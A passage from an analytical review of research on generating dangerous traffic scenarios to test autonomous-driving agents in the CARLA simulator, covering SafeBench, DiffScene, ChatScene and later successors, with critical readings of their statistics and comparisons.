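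These collision rates are not estimates of road risk, and the selection of scenarios inflates them further. The team selected scenarios that made these four agents crash, then scored the same four agents on them. Each scenario had made at least two of the four crash, so their average collision rate, which was 0.75, had to be roughly 0.5 or higher.

Seven agents that were not used to select the scenarios provide a fairer test. They used the same learning algorithms as the original four but had more information: the directions of the car and its route, a bird's-eye map, or a front camera. Their collision rates ranged from 0.416 to 0.829 and averaged 0.67. One of them, SAC with the map, scored 0.840 in benign traffic. Given the weight of collisions in that score, its collision rate there was at most about 0.32, compared with 0.782 in the selected scenarios. The scenarios were thus also dangerous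 for agents not used in the selection, although all seven were similar to the original four.

The same bias weakens a conclusion about sensors. Xu and colleagues argue that the bird's-eye map is the most helpful input, because agents with the map had the lowest collision rates and agents with the four basic inputs had the highest. But the scenarios had been selected to defeat the basic agents. The map's advantage also depends almost entirely on PPO, whose collision rate with it was 0.416. SAC's was 0.782 with the map, not much better than 0.829 without it.

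The map helped PPO in Red-light Running, where its score rose from 0.755 to 0.918. This makes sense because the four basic inputs contain no information about a car approaching from the side. In Vehicle Passing, PPO's score fell from 0.432 to 0.393 with the map, so seeing the other cars was not enough to get around the obstacle safely.

The agents' training may explain part of their poor performance. They all learned in benign traffic, typically for about a day. Their reward function deducted 1 point for a collision or for leaving the lane, but 10 points for exceeding a speed limit. An agent that crashed may also have lost the reward it would have earned on the rest of the route. The agents were research baselines, so their failures don't show how a commercial driving system would cope.

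Xu and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They tested only reinforcement learning agents, and they name Baidu's Apollo and Openpilot as systems to test in future. They also say that a simulator cannot reproduce real conditions exactly, so developers still need to test on a track before putting a system on the road.

### Is there a trade-off between ordinary and dangerous driving?

One of the paper's main claims is that agents face a trade-off between performance in benign scenarios and in dangerous ones. Of the four basic agents, SAC scored best in benign scenarios and worst in dangerous ones. PPO scored best in dangerous scenarios but slightly lower than SAC and TD3 in benign ones. SAC and PPO showed the same pattern when both had the map and when both had the camera.

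The evidence for a general trade-off between benign and dangerous driving scores is weak. SAC came last among the basic agents by only 0.001, just behind DDPG, which was also by far the worst in benign traffic. When the agents received directions as extra input, TD3 beat both SAC and PPO in benign and dangerous scenarios. Across all 11 agents, the correlation between the two scores is practically zero (about −0.03), whereas a real trade-off would make it clearly negative. The paper gives no error bars for the driving scores, so readers can't tell which differences would remain if the agents were retrained with another random seed. The results do show that an agent's score in benign traffic is a poor predictor of its score in dangerous scenarios, which is enough reason to test both.

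Xu and colleagues describe a second trade-off, between safety and completing the route. SAC finished its routes fastest and crashed most often. PPO completed the largest share of its routes but ran the most red lights and stop signs. However, PPO also had the fewest collisions, which is the most important safety metric, and it may have run more lights only because it got far enough to reach them.

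The appendix misstates a result in support of this second trade-off. It reports that route completion for PPO with the map was 10.1 per cent below SAC's, but 10.1 per cent is the gap in route *following*. PPO's route completion was higher, at 0.756 compared with 0.674 for SAC.

### Tests of perception

SafeBench can also test the parts of a car that recognise objects, and its attacks on these parts show the influence of Bo Li's group most clearly. Point Attack follows a 2019 method by Chong Xiang, Charles Qi and Bo Li. The changes to whole objects follow a 2021 paper by Linyi Li, Bo Li and colleagues on certifying that a model withstands such changes. Scene Attack came from the two groups' joint work on SAG.

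The LiDAR test used the same three attacks, four models and overlap score as the SAG experiments, and the results followed the same pattern. PointNet++ scored 0.81 in ordinary scenes, 0.80 under Point Attack, 0.52 under Scene Attack and 0.40 under Pose Attack. The strongest model, Cylinder3D, scored 0.96 in ordinary scenes and at least 0.86 under every attack.

A separate test placed objects in front of a stationary car and varied them. The team changed the type and colour of vehicles and the body shape and skin colour of pedestrians, and rotated every object. They compared two detectors by average precision, which combines how many objects a detector finds with how many of its detections are correct:

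| Detector | Sensors | Precision, ordinary data | Precision, altered data |
|---|---|---|---|
| SECOND | LiDAR | 86.8% | 59.8% |
| CLOCs | LiDAR and camera | 76.5% | 62.0% |

These figures are for three-dimensional detection at moderate difficulty. Xu and colleagues suggest that CLOCs lost less because its two sensors complement each other, and they recommend combining sensors. Their explanation is plausible, but they tested only one detector of each kind, and the two differ in more than their sensors. The published precision figures cover only cars, so they don't show how the changes to pedestrians affected pedestrian detection.

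### The later software and the 2023 challenge

The team released a new version of the software after the paper. According to the SafeBench documentation, this version separates each object from the policy that controls it, so the same simulated car can follow a fixed rule in one run and a learned attack in the next. Users can train a driving agent against fixed scenarios, train the scenarios against a fixed agent, or fix both and evaluate. The software can run up to four scenarios at once on one map.

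The new version also supports Scenic. For each Scenic file, the software draws a set number of random scenes, keeps the most adversarial ones and tests the ego vehicle on them. *ChatScene* later relied on this function. The code last changed in February 2024, according to the software index ecosyste.ms.

The new software was the basis for a public challenge at CVPR 2023, a computer vision conference. Chejian Xu, Wenhao Ding, Zhao and Li organised the accompanying workshop with others from their universities and from Berkeley, according to the trust-ai workshop site. The challenge had four tracks, which SafeBench's *Challenge Tracks* describes in detail:

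- **Perception attack:** design textures for objects such as stop signs that make object detectors fail.
- **Perception defence:** build a detector that withstands such textures.
- **Planning attack:** design traffic scenarios in which driving agents crash or fail to finish their route.
- **Planning defence:** build an agent that finishes its route without crashing in such scenarios.

The planning tracks used five metrics instead of ten: collisions, distance off the road, distance from the route, route left unfinished and running time. In the defence track, agents received perfect information about the surrounding vehicles and the traffic lights. This removed the main handicap of the basic agents in the 2022 paper, so a crash was more likely to result from a bad decision than from missing information.

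Submissions to the SafeBench challenge were due on 1 June 2023, and the top team was scheduled to present on 19 June, according to the challenge page. The organisers' pages list no entrants, winners or scores. Without published results, the challenge adds no evidence on how SafeBench's scenarios affect driving software from outside the two groups.

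## From diffusion models to language models, 2023 to 2026

The generators in SafeBench all came from earlier papers. The next generator the groups developed was *DiffScene*, which they also tested in CARLA. Xu and colleagues presented a first version in 2023 and the full paper at AAAI, an artificial intelligence conference, in April 2025.

DiffScene generates a surrounding car's states and actions at every moment of the run, whereas the joint flow generator of 2020 set only a cyclist's starting position and constant velocity.

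### Steering a diffusion model towards danger

To train a diffusion model, researchers add random noise to an example, a little at a time, until only noise is left. A neural network learns to recover the original from the noisy versions. The network can then produce new examples by starting from pure noise and removing a little at each step. Xu and colleagues trained theirs on 6,995 trajectories from ordinary traffic in CARLA, so on its own it produces ordinary driving.

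To get dangerous driving, they push every step in the direction that raises a danger score *J*:

τ<sub>k−1</sub> ∼ N(μ + Σg, Σ), with g = ∇J(τ)

Here τ<sub>k−1</sub> is the trajectory with *k* − 1 steps of noise left, μ is the network's estimate of it, Σ is the variance at that step, and *g* is the slope of *J*. As an invented example, suppose *J* rises by 2 for every metre the car moves forward. With a variance of 0.5, the push moves the car 1 metre. Near the end, with a variance of 0.01, the same slope moves it only 2 centimetres. The early steps can therefore change the car's plan, while the late ones mostly make small adjustments to it.

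The score is a weighted sum of three terms:

- a safety term, which rises as the car gets closer to the ego vehicle and includes a bonus for a collision
- a functionality term, the share of its route that the ego vehicle fails to complete
- a constraint term, which penalises the surrounding car for driving much faster or slower than normal

Finding the true value of *J* takes a simulator run, which doesn't provide a slope. The team therefore generated 5,000 trajectories for each traffic situation, computed *J* for all of them, and trained a second network on 4,000 to predict *J* and provide the slope. After each step, the program also resets the start of the trajectory to the car's real starting state.

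The tests covered three of SafeBench's eight situations, with 100 scenarios in each and three reinforcement learning agents (SAC, PPO and TD3):

| Situation | DiffScene's collision rate | Best of six other generators |
|---|---|---|
| Crossing Negotiation | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Red-light Running | 0.87 | 0.73 |
| Right-turn | 0.79 | 0.68 |

DiffScene's paths were also closer to benign driving than those of the four baselines on all three distance measures. But the benign paths came from a SAC agent driving the surrounding car in the simulator, so "natural" here means similar to a trained agent. The 2020 generator had instead used recordings of real road users. Danger also still conflicted with realism. When the team pushed more often at each step, collisions increased and the paths moved further from benign ones.

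Fine-tuning an agent on DiffScene's Crossing Negotiation scenarios cut its collision rate from 0.90 to 0.26. Scenarios from *Learning-to-collide*, the best older method, did almost as well, cutting it to 0.32. The share of the route that the DiffScene-trained agent left unfinished also fell, from 36 to 11 per cent, so it had not simply learned to stop. Some other retrained agents apparently had learned to stop, because Xu and colleagues left out collision rates from agents that failed to complete more than 70 per cent of the route.

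### ChatScene and its authors

*ChatScene* appeared at CVPR in June 2024. Li's group wrote it alone, but it runs on SafeBench, whose authors include Xu and Li. It also shares an NSF grant with SafeBench and DiffScene.

Zhao and Li do not appear to have co-written a language-model paper on driving scenarios. Zhao's lab took up retrieval separately in RealGen (2023), which presents a generator that retrieves existing traffic examples to guide new ones. Ding and Zhao wrote it with three co-authors from outside Li's group.

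### From a sentence to a simulation

ChatScene starts by prompting GPT-4 to describe a dangerous situation. In the paper's main example, GPT-4 describes an ego vehicle on a straight road and a car ahead that brakes suddenly as the ego vehicle approaches. ChatScene then prompts GPT-4, using worked examples, to split this description into behaviour, road geometry and starting position.

Another model, Sentence-T5, turns each part into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The program compares these numbers with those of descriptions in a database and retrieves the Scenic code attached to the closest match:

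| Part | What the retrieved code does | Values drawn at random |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | The car follows its lane and brakes when the ego vehicle comes within a trigger distance | Speed 0–10, trigger distance 0–20, braking strength 0–1 |
| Road geometry | Places the ego vehicle in a lane more than 50 metres from a junction | The lane |
| Starting position | Places the other car ahead on the same road | Gap 0–30 |

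The program joins these snippets to a standard header that names the map and the car model, and CARLA runs the resulting script. A reinforcement learning agent drives the ego vehicle, so the script doesn't need to define its behaviour. Each run draws new values and produces a different version of the scene.

Zhang, Xu and Li say in *ChatScene* that asking GPT-4 for the whole script often produces code that doesn't compile or that calls functions Scenic doesn't have, probably because language models have seen few Scenic programs. They therefore had the code written at an earlier stage, where people could check it. They split examples from the Scenic repository into snippets by hand, asked GPT-4 for more, and corrected the new ones manually. GPT-4 also reworded each description several times to make a match more likely.

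The code is therefore reliable partly because of human work. People also monitored GPT-4's output during the experiments, so the results did not come from a fully automatic system.

### Narrowing the ranges

A trigger distance chosen at random between 0 and 20 often leads to no collision, so ChatScene records the values that do lead to collisions, calculates their mean and standard deviation, and draws the next values from within one standard deviation of the mean.

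In an invented example, the ego vehicle crashes at trigger distances of 4, 6, 8 and 10. The mean is 7 and the standard deviation is about 2.2, so the range narrows from 0–20 to about 4.8–9.2. In the experiments, this update happened every 10 simulations.

The rule assumes a single cluster of dangerous values, an assumption that also limited *Learning to Collide* in 2020. If the crashes had occurred at 2, 3, 17 and 18, the new range would be about 2.5 to 17.5. Most of it would lie between the two clusters, where no crash had occurred, and it would exclude the crashes at 2 and 18. ChatScene guards against this by using several descriptions, each with its own ranges.

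### How strong is the evidence for ChatScene?

The team compared ChatScene with SafeBench's four generators. They also fine-tuned a SAC agent on each generator's scenarios, separately for each situation. Before fine-tuning, the agent's collision rate was 0.559.

| Generator | Collision rate | Overall score | Agent's collision rate after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning-to-collide | 0.584 | 0.619 | 0.210 |
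| AdvSim | 0.586 | 0.620 | 0.216 |
| Carla Scenario Generator | 0.676 | 0.573 | 0.176 |
| Adversarial Trajectory Optimization | 0.627 | 0.596 | 0.135 |
| ChatScene | 0.831 | 0.482 | 0.043 |

The gains of 15, 9 and 51 per cent reported in *ChatScene* are differences in percentage points. In relative terms, its scenarios caused 23 per cent more collisions than the best baseline's (collision rates of 0.831 and 0.676). The agent fine-tuned on them crashed 68 per cent less often than the best alternative, and 92 per cent less often than before fine-tuning.

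ChatScene's collision rate is higher largely because it stays consistent across agents. Against SAC, *Adversarial Trajectory Optimization* reached 0.814, close to ChatScene's 0.825. Against PPO, it reached only 0.310, while ChatScene reached 0.811.

However, the generators did not work under the same conditions. ChatScene had five descriptions for each situation, while each baseline had one scenario. For every description and route, ChatScene ran 50 simulations and kept two in which the surrogate crashed and had the lowest overall scores, leaving 100 of 2,500 scenes per situation. The baselines also searched for dangerous scenes, and SafeBench selected the worst of theirs, so the comparison has some value, but it tests the whole procedure. The team did not give hand-written descriptions the same search and selection, so nobody knows how much of the gain comes from the language model.

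The evidence on variety has a similar weakness. The team added a measure of diversity, which SafeBench had lacked, based on how far apart the other road users were at the same moment in different scenes. ChatScene scored 4.567 and the best baseline 1.694. However, the score measures distance between paths, not variety in the kinds of accident. All five descriptions for Straight Obstacle involve a pedestrian who enters the road and stops, and three of them differ mainly in whether the pedestrian emerges from behind a bus stop, a parked car or a vending machine.

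For the fine-tuning test, the team trained the agent on eight routes and tested it on every generator's scenarios on two others. With long training, the agent learned to avoid crashes by stopping. The team therefore compared versions saved at intervals of 50 training runs and reported the one with the lowest collision rate among those that completed more than 30 per cent of the route. They describe no separate set of scenarios for choosing it, so the fine-tuned agents' collision rates in the table are probably all too low.

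The overall score can't rule out excessive caution either. ChatScene's fine-tuned agent scored 0.905, about what a parked car would score under SafeBench's weights. Route completion figures would show whether the agent was too cautious, but the fine-tuning results don't include them.

Another team has since found a similar benefit from fine-tuning. Ruan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ScenePilot*, fine-tuned a SAC agent on ChatScene's scenarios, and its collision rate fell from 0.854 to 0.134. The remaining crashes were concentrated in Lane Changing (0.550) and Unprotected Left-turn (0.400). Fine-tuning on ScenePilot's own scenarios gave a lower average collision rate, 0.072, but ChatScene's scenarios were better at reducing collisions with pedestrians and cyclists on straight roads and at turns.

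### When the database has no good match

ChatScene's retrieval works best when someone has already stored a suitable snippet. Gao, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *Chat2Scenic*, tested this limit with 123 descriptions from American crash data, United Nations vehicle regulations and the CARLA driving competition. They ran three systems with the same language model, Gemini 3 Flash:

| System | How it produces the code | Scripts that ran | Match with the description, if the script ran |
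|---|---|---|---|
| ChatScene | Assembles stored snippets | 30% | 37% |
| NL2Scenic | Writes the whole script | 16% | 67% |
| Chat2Scenic | Writes one part at a time | 76% | 76% |

The low figure for NL2Scenic supports the original argument against writing whole scripts. But even when ChatScene's scripts ran, they usually showed the wrong thing. They scored below 8 per cent on the scene's objects and their behaviour, probably because the nearest stored snippet can still be a poor match.

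Chat2Scenic also retrieves examples, but the language model adapts them using the code it has already written as context, which helps the parts fit together. It takes 222 seconds per scenario, compared with 10 for ChatScene. Gao and colleagues measured whether the scripts run and match their descriptions, but not whether the scenarios are dangerous.

### Successors on SafeBench

Other teams have used SafeBench to compete directly with ChatScene. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026), none of whom belongs to either group, presented ScenGE at AAAI in *Adversarial Generation and Collaborative Evolution of Safety-Critical Scenarios for Autonomous Vehicles*.

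ScenGE gives a language model traffic regulations, driving-test questions and descriptions of typical crashes, and prompts it to generate a road user who breaks the rules in a plausible way. It then adds ten background vehicles, picks the four most relevant to the encounter, and alters their paths to block the ego vehicle's view and escape routes. Altering six vehicles instead of four lowered the collision rate from 0.820 to 0.781, perhaps because the obvious disorder made the agents drive cautiously.

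Liu and colleagues report that ScenGE improves on earlier methods by an average of 31.96 per cent. This figure is the difference in percentage points between ScenGE's score of 0.820 and the mean score of its five baselines. ChatScene, the strongest baseline, scored 0.751 in this comparison, about 7 points below ScenGE. ChatScene's own paper had reported a score of 0.831, higher than ScenGE's.

The results for the other four baselines are harder to explain. Within each of six of the eight situations, all four collision rates differ from those in ChatScene's paper by exactly the same amount. In Red-light Running, for example, each is 0.393 lower. Separate reruns of four different generators would be unlikely to produce identical shifts, so these figures can't be treated as new measurements. ScenGE's baseline results for fine-tuning are identical to the ones ChatScene published, so ScenGE's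 small advantage in fine-tuning (0.031 against 0.043) is also unreliable.

ScenePilot, from the University of Macau, addresses crashes that no driver could avoid. A car travelling at 20 metres per second and braking at 8 metres per second squared needs 20²/(2 × 8) = 25 metres to stop. If a pedestrian appears 15 metres ahead, braking alone can't prevent a collision, so the crash reveals a weakness in the software only if the car could have steered around the pedestrian.

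ScenePilot estimates at every moment whether braking or steering could still prevent a collision. It trains the attacking road user to increase the danger while a collision is avoidable, and to back off when it is about to become unavoidable. Ruan and colleagues found that ChatScene's scenes contained more moments when a collision was unavoidable than ScenePilot's did, even without counting the last 0.8 seconds before each crash. Some of ChatScene's collisions may therefore be weak evidence about the quality of the driving software. ScenePilot had an advantage in this comparison because it was trained on the same measure of avoidability.

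ScenePilot's collision rate was 0.893, the highest of the methods compared. Ruan and colleagues say they ran all methods under matched conditions, but the rates they give for ChatScene, ScenGE and SafeBench's four generators are the same as the published ones. So the lead of 6 percentage points over ChatScene is best read as a comparison of results from different papers.

### Beyond simple learning agents

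DiffScene and ChatScene were tested only on reinforcement learning agents, and ChatScene's agents received just four numbers as input. Ruan and colleagues tried a wider range. They built 100 Unprotected Left-turn scenarios against CARLA's Autopilot and replayed them with six other driving systems:

| Driving system | How it drives | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|
| Autopilot | CARLA's own traffic controller | 0.11 |
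| AIM-BEV | Neural network with privileged information from the simulator | 0.15 |
| TransFuser | Neural network with raw sensor data | 0.16 |
| BehaviorAgent | Hand-written rules | 0.77 |
| TD3 | Reinforcement learning, four inputs | 0.57 |
| SAC | Reinforcement learning, four inputs | 0.79 |
| PPO | Reinforcement learning, four inputs | 0.88 |

The three best systems crashed in 11 to 16 per cent of the scenarios, even though the search had targeted one of them. This is strong evidence that the collision rates above 0.8 in this line of work are due in large part to weak agents. However, the test covered only one situation and did not include ChatScene's scenarios.

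ScenGE's effect on a more capable system was also modest. LMDrive, which uses a large vision-language model to drive, scored 87.7 on harmless routes, 83.7 with one dangerous road user, and 80.4 when the background traffic was altered too. The last score had a spread of 5.5 points, so chance could explain much of the difference.

Liu and colleagues also ran two scenarios 15 times each on a closed road with a real automated car, whose make they did not disclose. The car reacted too late to a pedestrian in 11 runs and failed to change course for a scooter in 9. These tests show that the situations can cause a real car to fail. But the team reports no failure rates for easier versions or for another generator's scenarios, so the tests don't show that ScenGE is better at finding such situations.

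Work outside SafeBench suggests that generated scenarios can also improve stronger systems. *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (Seyam, Wiederer and colleagues, 2026) studied two neural planners, one of them DiffusionDrive, on NeuroNCAP, another simulated collision test. In 95.9 per cent of DiffusionDrive's collisions, the system had detected the danger reliably but planned badly.

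The team trained a separate surrogate to imitate each planner's decisions, then searched for scenes that made it fail. Fine-tuning on those scenes cut DiffusionDrive's collision rate from 37.5 to 19.2 per cent and SparseDrive's from 28.0 to 12.2 per cent. Both planners largely kept their performance in normal driving.
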